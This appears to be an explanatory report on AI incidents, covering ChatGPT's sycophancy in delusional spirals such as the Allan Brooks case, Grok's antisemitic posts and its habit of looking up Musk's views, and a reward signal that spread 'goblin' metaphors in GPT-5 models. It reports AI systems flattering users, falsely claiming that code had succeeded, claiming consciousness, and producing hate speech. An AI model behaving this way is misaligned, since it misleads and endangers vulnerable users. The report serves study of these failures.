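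Futurism complained that OpenAI sent the same prepared statement to one publication after another for at least five weeks that summer. The statement acknowledged that ChatGPT can feel more personal than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people. By November, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that The Wall Street Journal looked at 96,000 chats that users had posted online and found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. Neither count can be used to calculate a rate, because the first depends on who contacted a newspaper and the second on who chose to publish a chat.

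### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, who gave the New York Times his entire chat history. According to the Times article, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

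Brooks began the conversation on 6 May by asking ChatGPT to explain the number pi, after watching a video about it with his son. He said that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where ChatGPT's answers, fairly accurate until then, became flattering. Around midnight, eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

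Over the following days ChatGPT, which Brooks now called Lawrence, developed a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. It claimed to have used the theory to break the encryption that protects payments, and urged him to warn the authorities. Brooks wrote to security experts and to the US National Security Agency. When almost nobody replied, ChatGPT told him that the silence was a sign of how serious his findings were, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

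Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, examined the work for the Times and found that it blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack the encryption. When they made little headway, it falsely reported that they had succeeded. Brooks could not tell that the report was false, and neither could his friend Louis, who was drawn in through text messages and screenshots. Louis's belief is some evidence that the output could persuade even someone who had not spent hundreds of hours with it.

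Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". After a long argument, ChatGPT admitted the discoveries were not real. Brooks then posted about his experience on Reddit, where the Times found him, and he helped start a support group. Another user, James, was still trying to rescue what he took to be a conscious chatbot when he came across the Times article. He recognized his own case after a few paragraphs, according to Michigan Public.

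### How agreement builds on itself

The proposed mechanism combines sycophancy with feedback, in which a model's earlier replies shape its next one. The same feedback probably prolonged Bing Chat's quarrels. A user suggests a vague idea, and the model calls it promising. The user takes this as confirmation and makes a bolder claim. The model is more likely to praise the new claim too because its earlier praise is already in the conversation, and this gives the user more to build on.

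Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on a scene rather than contradict it. After days of dialogue about a revolutionary discovery, advice to get some sleep would have fit the story poorly. The topics of the conversations may also have contributed, since later research found that models drift from their usual persona in philosophical and emotional conversations.

Starting a new chat did not necessarily break the pattern. In February 2025, OpenAI introduced a memory feature that carries information from earlier chats into new ones. Reports of delusional chats increased at about the same time. But OpenAI also updated GPT-4o in late March, and ChatGPT gained users throughout the spring, so the timing alone cannot show how much memory contributed.

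The Times tested whether other models would behave the same way by giving parts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever they took over, both responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his supposed breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Yet Gemini had dismissed the theory when Brooks described it in a fresh chat, which suggests that the preceding conversation mattered more than which chatbot he used. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, and the reporters may not have used the same version of Gemini as Brooks.

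The mechanism also explains why his reality checks failed. A reassuring answer should raise a person's confidence only if it is more likely when the idea is sound than when it is not:

odds after = odds before × P(reassurance | sound) / P(reassurance | unsound)

Suppose ten experts work independently and each is twice as likely to approve a sound theory as an unsound one. If all ten approve, the odds that the theory is sound rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a chatbot would approve the theory whether or not it was sound, the odds stay the same even after 50 approvals. Brooks had no easy way of knowing that ChatGPT would have approved his theory in either case.

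*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat histories of people harmed by delusional conversations with chatbots, including one who died by suicide. The recurring features were encouragement of the user's delusions of grandeur, affectionate language and mistaken ideas about whether the AI was conscious. Conversations with relationship themes tended to become extremely long. Because the logs come only from people who were harmed, they don't show how often the same themes occur without harm.

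### Why tests of single answers missed it

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, had just sued the company.

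An offline evaluation that scores one answer to one prompt can be misleading because it starts with an empty conversation, where the safeguards are strongest. When Brooks gave Gemini his theory in a single message, it rejected the theory, and a tester would have recorded a pass. A Gemini model failed only when the same ideas followed a history of agreement.

Graders who read replies one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who read the Brooks transcript, said a single reply was "never that disturbing," although the harm was clear from the whole. Each reply went only slightly further than the last. In August, OpenAI gave a similar example, in which a user cheerfully says that two nights without sleep have made them invincible and able to drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it by asking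 curious questions. The message does not mention illness or suicide, so a filter for crisis language has little to detect.

Realistic tests of long conversations are harder to build because each user message depends on the model's last reply. A tester can replay a recorded conversation, but then the model being tested continues from replies that another model wrote. A second model can play the user instead, but then the result depends on how well it imitates a person losing touch with reality.

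### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI first publicly admitted a fault of this kind on 4 August 2025, about five months after the emails to Altman, writing that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Three days later it replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5. Users protested, and that weekend Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

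OpenAI made a larger change on 3 October 2025, when it updated GPT-5 with the help of more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated replies from different versions of the model. It also began to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. On 27 October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the company was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for every new model.

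Estimates of the improvement vary depending on who made them. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated graders rated 92% of the October model's replies as compliant with its policy, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. The company estimated that the October update cut faulty replies in such conversations by 65% in production traffic. It had earlier reported that the August version gave at least 25% fewer faulty replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If these figures are comparable, the October model would give about 74% fewer faulty replies than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). Clinicians who compared the two models directly found a 39% reduction.

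The clinicians judged especially hard cases, which may explain part of the difference. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the subjects they rated. Their figure is still the better one to use, because the automated graders applied the same definitions OpenAI used to train the model.

OpenAI also built a set of long conversations and reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. It published this result for suicide and self-harm, but gave no separate figure for long conversations about delusions. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 much better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still missed harmful patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made meaningful progress on this. In May 2026,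 OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates for risks that emerge gradually.

### The 0.07% estimate

OpenAI's October post also gave its first estimate of how many users might be affected. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, a state of extreme energy and elevated or irritable mood. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people. Another 0.15% figure, or 1.2 million people, applied to users who showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so the numbers cannot be added.

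OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations using detailed written definitions of worrying signs. Outside clinicians had reviewed the definitions. The company warned that its estimates might change substantially, because small measurement errors have a large effect when the signs are rare. In a hypothetical example, 300 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. The system detects 240 of them and wrongly flags 460 of the other 999,700, an error rate below one in 2,000. It flags 700 people in all, or 0.07%, more than twice the true share. If it instead missed many real cases and raised few false alarms, the estimate would be too low. OpenAI did not publish the error rates outsiders would need to correct the figure.

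The estimate also covers one week, so it does not measure how many different people show such signs over a year. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did the analysis after releasing GPT-5. There is no comparable figure for the spring of 2025, when Brooks and Torres were talking to GPT-4o.

The estimate of 560,000 includes everyone who showed signs, whatever the reason. Many would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have received a sensible answer from it. The estimate is therefore much better evidence of how often the model faces this situation than of how often it makes things worse.

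### The dispute over causation

Clinicians disagree even about Brooks's case. Vasan, who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and said the chatbot had turned a spark into a fire. She also thought it significant that he was using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked it for decades without such problems. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

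In his lawsuit against OpenAI (Tech Justice Law, 2025), Brooks argues that ChatGPT served him well for nearly two years and then changed without warning. His experience offers some support for this claim because it compares the same man's use before and after the updates of early 2025. But his use also changed, from recipes and advice about his divorce to a theory of the universe, and his cannabis use increased during those weeks.

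Some psychiatrists treat the harm as established. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed OpenAI's August statement as an admission that ChatGPT was harming vulnerable users. That goes further than the statement, in which OpenAI admitted that its model had failed to recognize delusions but did not say that the model had caused them.

Skeptics point to other explanations, such as earlier illness, drugs and the number of users. Among 800 million people, many will develop psychosis in a given year, and some of them will be using ChatGPT at the time. Mania can also make someone talk to a chatbot all night, so long sessions may be a symptom of it. In June 2026, BMC Psychiatry published the case of a man whose chatbot had confirmed his delusions and contradicted his doctors. The doctors who reported the case diagnosed substance-induced psychosis and wrote that they could not prove the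 chatbot had caused it, according to Kurir's *AI psihoza zavladala svetom*.

Altman described those at risk as "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people, though most of them will never become psychotic.

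The largest clinical study so far appeared in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), the records of 73 patients mentioned AI in a relevant way, and contact with a chatbot had worsened the condition of 28 of them (0.013% of all patients). The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing distorted ideas in 18 cases, was itself the object of the delusion in 6, had set off symptoms in 3 previously healthy people, and had helped construct the delusion in 1 case.

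For 17 of the 28 patients (61%), this was their first psychotic episode, compared with about 18% of the patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The 28 did not differ from the others in past hospital stays, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts, according to Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026). This counts against the view that chatbots merely feature in the delusions of people with a long psychiatric history.

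However, the study could only describe these patients, not test whether the chatbot was responsible, because the researchers selected records in which it appeared to have worsened symptoms. The 0.013% is probably too low, since a record mentions a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or a clinician asked. Comparing how often conversations showed signs of psychosis before and after the March 2025 GPT-4o update would be more informative, but only OpenAI has the data.

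### Long conversations as a test

Researchers can study the model's part more rigorously by giving the same conversation to several models. In April 2026, a team from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support delusional ideas, including when users wanted to stop taking psychiatric medication. Claude and GPT-5.2 interrupted such conversations and advised the user to seek help, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*. So long conversations do not make every model equally compliant, and developers can at least partly control the behavior.

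In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants read spiraling conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. One noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and asked the user to "stay with me". GPT-5 generally did better, but one of its replies redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Another reader first thought GPT-5 was encouraging a delusion, but on rereading decided it was only repeating itself in elaborate language. An automatic grader could easily make the same mistake.

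*DelusionEval* (2026) uses 677 excerpts from real users' conversations, 12,591 turns in total, instead of invented users. A model continues each excerpt, and another model checks the reply for 16 kinds of behavior linked to delusional spirals. Chatbots current in August 2026 still showed such behavior. The excerpts come from conversations that went wrong, so the test is hard and the results reveal little about an average chat. They do show how a model responds after a long run of agreement, which is information OpenAI's testers lacked in early 2025.

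### In court

The lawsuits have not resolved causation either. In February 2026, a California court began coordinating a group of similar cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT.

Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His estate claims that ChatGPT confirmed, over hundreds of hours, his belief that his family was spying on him (Courthouse News). His mother had never used ChatGPT, according to a related suit described by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025). On 13 April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss the estate's case. He ruled only that the related state court proceedings were too different to replace it, according to Bloomberg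 Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026).

In the same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account blocked after a woman accused him of stalking her. She claims that GPT-4o drove his delusions. The judge also gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

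## Grok's extremist posts and searches for Elon Musk's views, 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who type "@grok" in a post on the social network X. Everyone on X can see a bad reply as soon as it appears, whereas the delusional conversations with ChatGPT stayed private for months. Within one week in July 2025, users found that Grok's account had praised Hitler and that the newly released Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions.

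xAI traced the Hitler posts to a few sentences of instructions rather than to training. Such a fault can appear overnight in a model that has already passed its tests.

### Two earlier changes to the prompt

xAI had already had trouble with Grok's system prompt twice that year. In February 2025, X users who read the prompt, which xAI left open to view, found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI explained that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company had removed it once people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025).

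For several hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court and experts have rejected. It did so even when a baseball podcast's X account asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

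The system prompt applies to every conversation, so an instruction about one subject can affect replies about any other. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the May episode as an example of a system prompt that inadvertently encourages bad behavior. Whoever made the change evidently wanted Grok to take a position on South Africa, but probably did not intend it to bring up the subject in answers to unrelated questions, such as those about baseball.

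xAI promised three remedies, listed in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, prevent employees from editing the prompt without a review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok's account produced far worse posts.

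### The posts of 8 July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the weekend, the company updated the published prompt to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. By Tuesday, Fortune (2025) was reporting complaints that the chatbot had moved to the right.

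That Tuesday, 8 July, Grok claimed to recognize a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and suggested that her surname, Steinberg, explained her behavior. When users asked what Grok meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

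The accusation was both false and antisemitic. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. Several users told Grok it had identified the wrong person. According to CBS News, it admitted the error more than once but kept making antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

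As word spread, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Those replies resulted partly from deliberate misuse, but the earlier ones went to users who were asking what a remark about a surname meant, not trying to defeat a safeguard.

xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 PM Pacific time. The company later wrote that it had noticed the problem that morning, so at least three hours passed before the shutdown. Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

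The explanations Grok generated were not reliable evidence of why it made the posts. They described the name "MechaHitler" as satire and attributed the praise of Hitler to an earlier version of the model. xAI also posted official statements from the Grok account, so readers had to work out which posts came from the company and which came from the model.

### The instructions xAI blamed

xAI published its explanation on 12 July. The Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces it at length. On 7 July at about 11 PM Pacific time, the company updated some of the code that prepares the input for the bot on X. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They remained active until the shutdown, which fits the 16 hours xAI gave.

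The old set contained 11 instructions. Most were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post or leaving out links. xAI blamed three of them:

- Grok speaks bluntly and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should pick up a post's tone, context and language and match them in its answer.
- Grok should answer as a person would and hold the reader's interest, without repeating what the post has already said.

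According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its usual values. If a thread contained hate speech, the instruction to reflect its tone made Grok continue in that tone when it should have refused. Microsoft had described similar behavior when Bing Chat adopted its users' tone, but Grok had explicit instructions to do so. The other two lines probably made the copying worse, because Grok had to add something new rather than repeat the original post, and its permission to offend meant that the addition could be a further insult.

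xAI ran ablations to find the responsible lines. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system, run it again on the same input, and check whether the fault disappears. Testing the 11 instructions one at a time requires 11 altered prompts, each run many times because the model's replies vary by chance.

Removing lines from a prompt to find which ones cause a behavior can mislead when the lines interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause a hostile reply, removing only one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. When the reply requires both, removing either one stops it, which can make each line seem harmful by itself. Testing every combination of 11 lines would take 2¹¹, or 2,048, prompts. xAI did not publish how many it tried or how often each produced extremist replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three lines were harmful separately or only together.

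The published "politically incorrect" instruction may also have contributed, because the model probably received it together with the old instructions for most of the 16 hours. Willison initially suspected the published lines, as shown in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, an archive from his blog. xAI removed them on the same Tuesday, so two changes to the instructions ended at about the same time, which makes their effects harder to separate.

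### Objections to xAI's account

TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called xAI's explanation "easily falsified". He wrote that in one of the most widely shared cases, Grok made the first bigoted remark in the thread and continued although several users objected. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

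Johnston's example refutes the simplest version of the explanation, in which Grok only echoed the post it was answering. It also counts against Musk's claim that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Grok could still have picked up extremist material by searching X while composing a reply, and users noticed that it seemed to draw on far-right troll accounts. Once Grok's first remark was in the thread, the instruction to match the context would also have applied to that remark.

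Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected instead that other companies' models don't produce Nazi content after a small change to the system prompt, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety when it built the model. He probably overstated how robust other models are, since Lu and colleagues got harmful answers from three of them by assigning them roles. But his main point still holds, because the instructions did not mention Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from the model's training or from posts on X.

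Musk partly agreed, writing on 12 July, the day of xAI's explanation, that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. xAI had said in its statement that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

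The two statements are compatible if the old instructions triggered a weakness already in the model, which remained after xAI deleted them. xAI's best evidence that the instructions were the trigger is that its other services, which used the same models without them, were not affected. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that users could still talk to Grok in a private tab after xAI froze its public account.

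### Why a test of the model does not cover the product

Training changes how a model predicts the next token, while an edit to the system prompt changes only the text it predicts from. If a developer tests a model with one prompt and releases it with another, the developer has not tested the version people use.

xAI said its usual checks covered the whole product. It first evaluated the language model alone, then connected it to the @grok bot and tested the two together, including how the bot's system prompt performed with the kinds of people found on X. xAI did not say whether it repeated these checks after the 7 July update. If it did, testers should have had a chance to notice the effects of the old instructions. The review that xAI introduced in May applied to edits of the prompt. It may not have covered this update, because an engineer changing the surrounding code would not have seemed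 to be editing the prompt.

The New York Times later measured how much the system prompt alone could change Grok's answers. Its reporters used the API to run Grok with system prompts from different times and asked it 41 political questions compiled by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarizes.

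Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably did not want any of its answers to move left. A developer who checked only the subjects that an edit was meant to change would have missed these side effects.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July, the day after it shut down the bot on X. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The app shows users a summary of these steps, along with any searches.

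Within two days, several users had noticed Grok searching for Musk's views. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, published a recording in which Grok looked up Musk's views before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians. *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions* reports that, by Howard's count, 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited were about Musk.

Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, bought a subscription to check this. He recounts in *Grok* (Willison, 2025) that he asked the chatbot which side it supported in the conflict and demanded a one-word answer. On the first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence", and answered "Israel".

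Willison then looked for an instruction that would explain this. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to consult sources representing all parties to a controversy. Neither this prompt nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that Grok had made the connection itself, since the prompt said it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had learned elsewhere that Musk owned xAI. The model's reasoning stated that it had no opinion of its own to give when asked what "you" think, and the nearest substitute it could find by searching was the views of xAI or Musk.

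Grok's response to a small change in wording supported this guess. Willison replaced "who do you" with "who should one", so the question was no longer about Grok's own opinion. Grok then ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on both sides, ignoring the request for a one-word answer. Other users found that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not on the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

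Grok did not always search for Musk's views. When another user tested Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The news agency AFP reported in *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases, although it did say that a New York mayoral candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". AFP also reported that Grok denied having any instruction to consult him. A model's description of its own instructions and its displayed reasoning are both weak evidence. The searches are better evidence because users could see the queries and the posts they returned.

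xAI confirmed the explanation on 15 July. It wrote that when someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. It also disclosed a related fault. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found a viral meme about the previous week's posts, and answered "MechaHitler". The publicity about one fault had thus helped to cause another.

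These faults differ from the posts of 8 July because Grok 4 had no instruction to look for Musk's views. They came from how the model reasoned when it had a search tool. A tester could have found them before release by asking Grok for its opinion on a few contested subjects and reading its searches. A check that scored only the final answer would probably have missed them.

### What xAI changed

After the Hitler posts, xAI deleted the old instructions and reorganized the code that had added them. It simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies to check that Grok now answered them properly. It also reported that it had added monitoring and pre-release checks. The simulations were a sensible way to confirm the repair, but they covered only threads where the fault had already appeared.

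xAI first changed Grok 4's system prompt. By 13 July, the prompt included a comment that relying on the developers' public statements was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI, and that a fix to the model itself was "in the works". Two days later, xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also told Grok not to trust or search for outside sources about its own identity.

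These instructions work around the habit without removing it from the model. Outside developers using the API can write their own system prompts, so a product built on Grok 4 might not have included the correction. It is unclear whether xAI made the promised fix to the model.

Publishing the prompts let outsiders follow the repairs line by line and let the New York Times use the old versions in its test. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) uses the public record to show how quickly xAI revised the instructions for its "Ask Grok" function, with edits on 12 and 15 July.

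But in the most serious case, the published prompts were incomplete. Willison found that they had never included the line about offending politically correct people, so anyone who checked GitHub on 8 July would have seen instructions that only looked complete. He called xAI's manual publishing process "clearly not adequate" and recommended updating the page automatically whenever a new prompt went into use. Automatic updates would not have helped if they had copied only the main prompt file, because the old lines came from other code. xAI would have to publish the full text that the model receives, apart from users' private data.

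xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that the company regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products. Anthropic published prompts too, though without the descriptions of some tools, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models.

### Criticism of xAI's testing

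xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and pointed to the Musk searches as an undocumented behavior that had appeared after release. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

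Both could be right, because Grok 4 could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still search for Musk's views when asked about abortion. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, joined the criticism and said that even DeepSeek's R1 model at least sometimes needs a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around its safeguards, before it misbehaves (Futurism). Marks and Barak work for xAI's competitors, but xAI could have answered them by publishing its test results.

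### Evidence from late 2025 and 2026

Musk still wanted a chatbot that offended progressive opinion. In March 2026 he promoted a new version with the words "Grok 4.20 is BASED" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). "Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions, and the instructions xAI deleted in July 2025 had told Grok to be "maximally based". Early in 2026, an anonymous former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, according to The Decoder. Given that source, the remark is better evidence of discontent than of which tests xAI ran.

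Grok's habit of copying a user's tone is also hard to judge from examples. In an undated exchange in *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of the bot's replies on X, a user swore at Grok after asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok swore back while correctly explaining that heat affects the proteins in muscle. Many users would find this kind of reply funny, which may be why xAI once asked for this style.

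*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) provides the clearest sign that xAI's openness had limits. It measured how strongly models endorsed ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, Grok 4's scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92, averaging 33.2. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75, averaging 71.0. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times.

xAI had not announced a new version. On 7 November, Musk shared a post that cited sources inside the company about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI provided no official documentation. The paper concludes that a silent change of configuration caused the shift. The steady API scores support this, although xAI could also have put a different version of the model behind the website. A tester who used only the API would have seen no change at all.

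## The spread of goblin metaphors in GPT-5 models, 2025 to 2026

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often, usually as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins." The habit did no known harm. OpenAI traced it to a single reward signal and described the search on 29 April 2026 in *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026). Its cause is therefore better documented than the causes of most behaviors first found by users.

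### Who noticed first

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

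Users prompted the check by complaining about the model's manner in general, but an employee suggested looking for the word "goblin."

OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming and did not pursue them. Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* describes this as choosing to ignore the finding. That is a little harsh, since all the company knew in November was that its chatbot was using a harmless word more often. But the delay mattered, because OpenAI began training another model before it knew the cause.

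The company returned to the question after GPT-5.4 came out, when both users and staff noticed a much larger rise.

### From a personality setting to a reward signal

Each of the personalities that ChatGPT offered had its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" told the model that it was an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and should use playful language to undercut pretension. When OpenAI analyzed its production traffic, it found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio of the two rates is

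(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in responses using the Nerdy personality as in other responses. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, to about 40 times the earlier level. They rose by 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

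The Nerdy prompt could explain some of this, because it called for playfulness. But it did not mention goblins, and the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither, because requests for fantasy stories could have distorted a comparison across different tasks.

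One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. That percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favoring creature words. If creature words had no effect on the scores and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of 21 would favor them only about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance.

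Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not specify whether people or another model graded the answers. Either way, a grader scoring answers for playful language could easily have counted "little goblin" as an example.

### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins also appeared without it, the company tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

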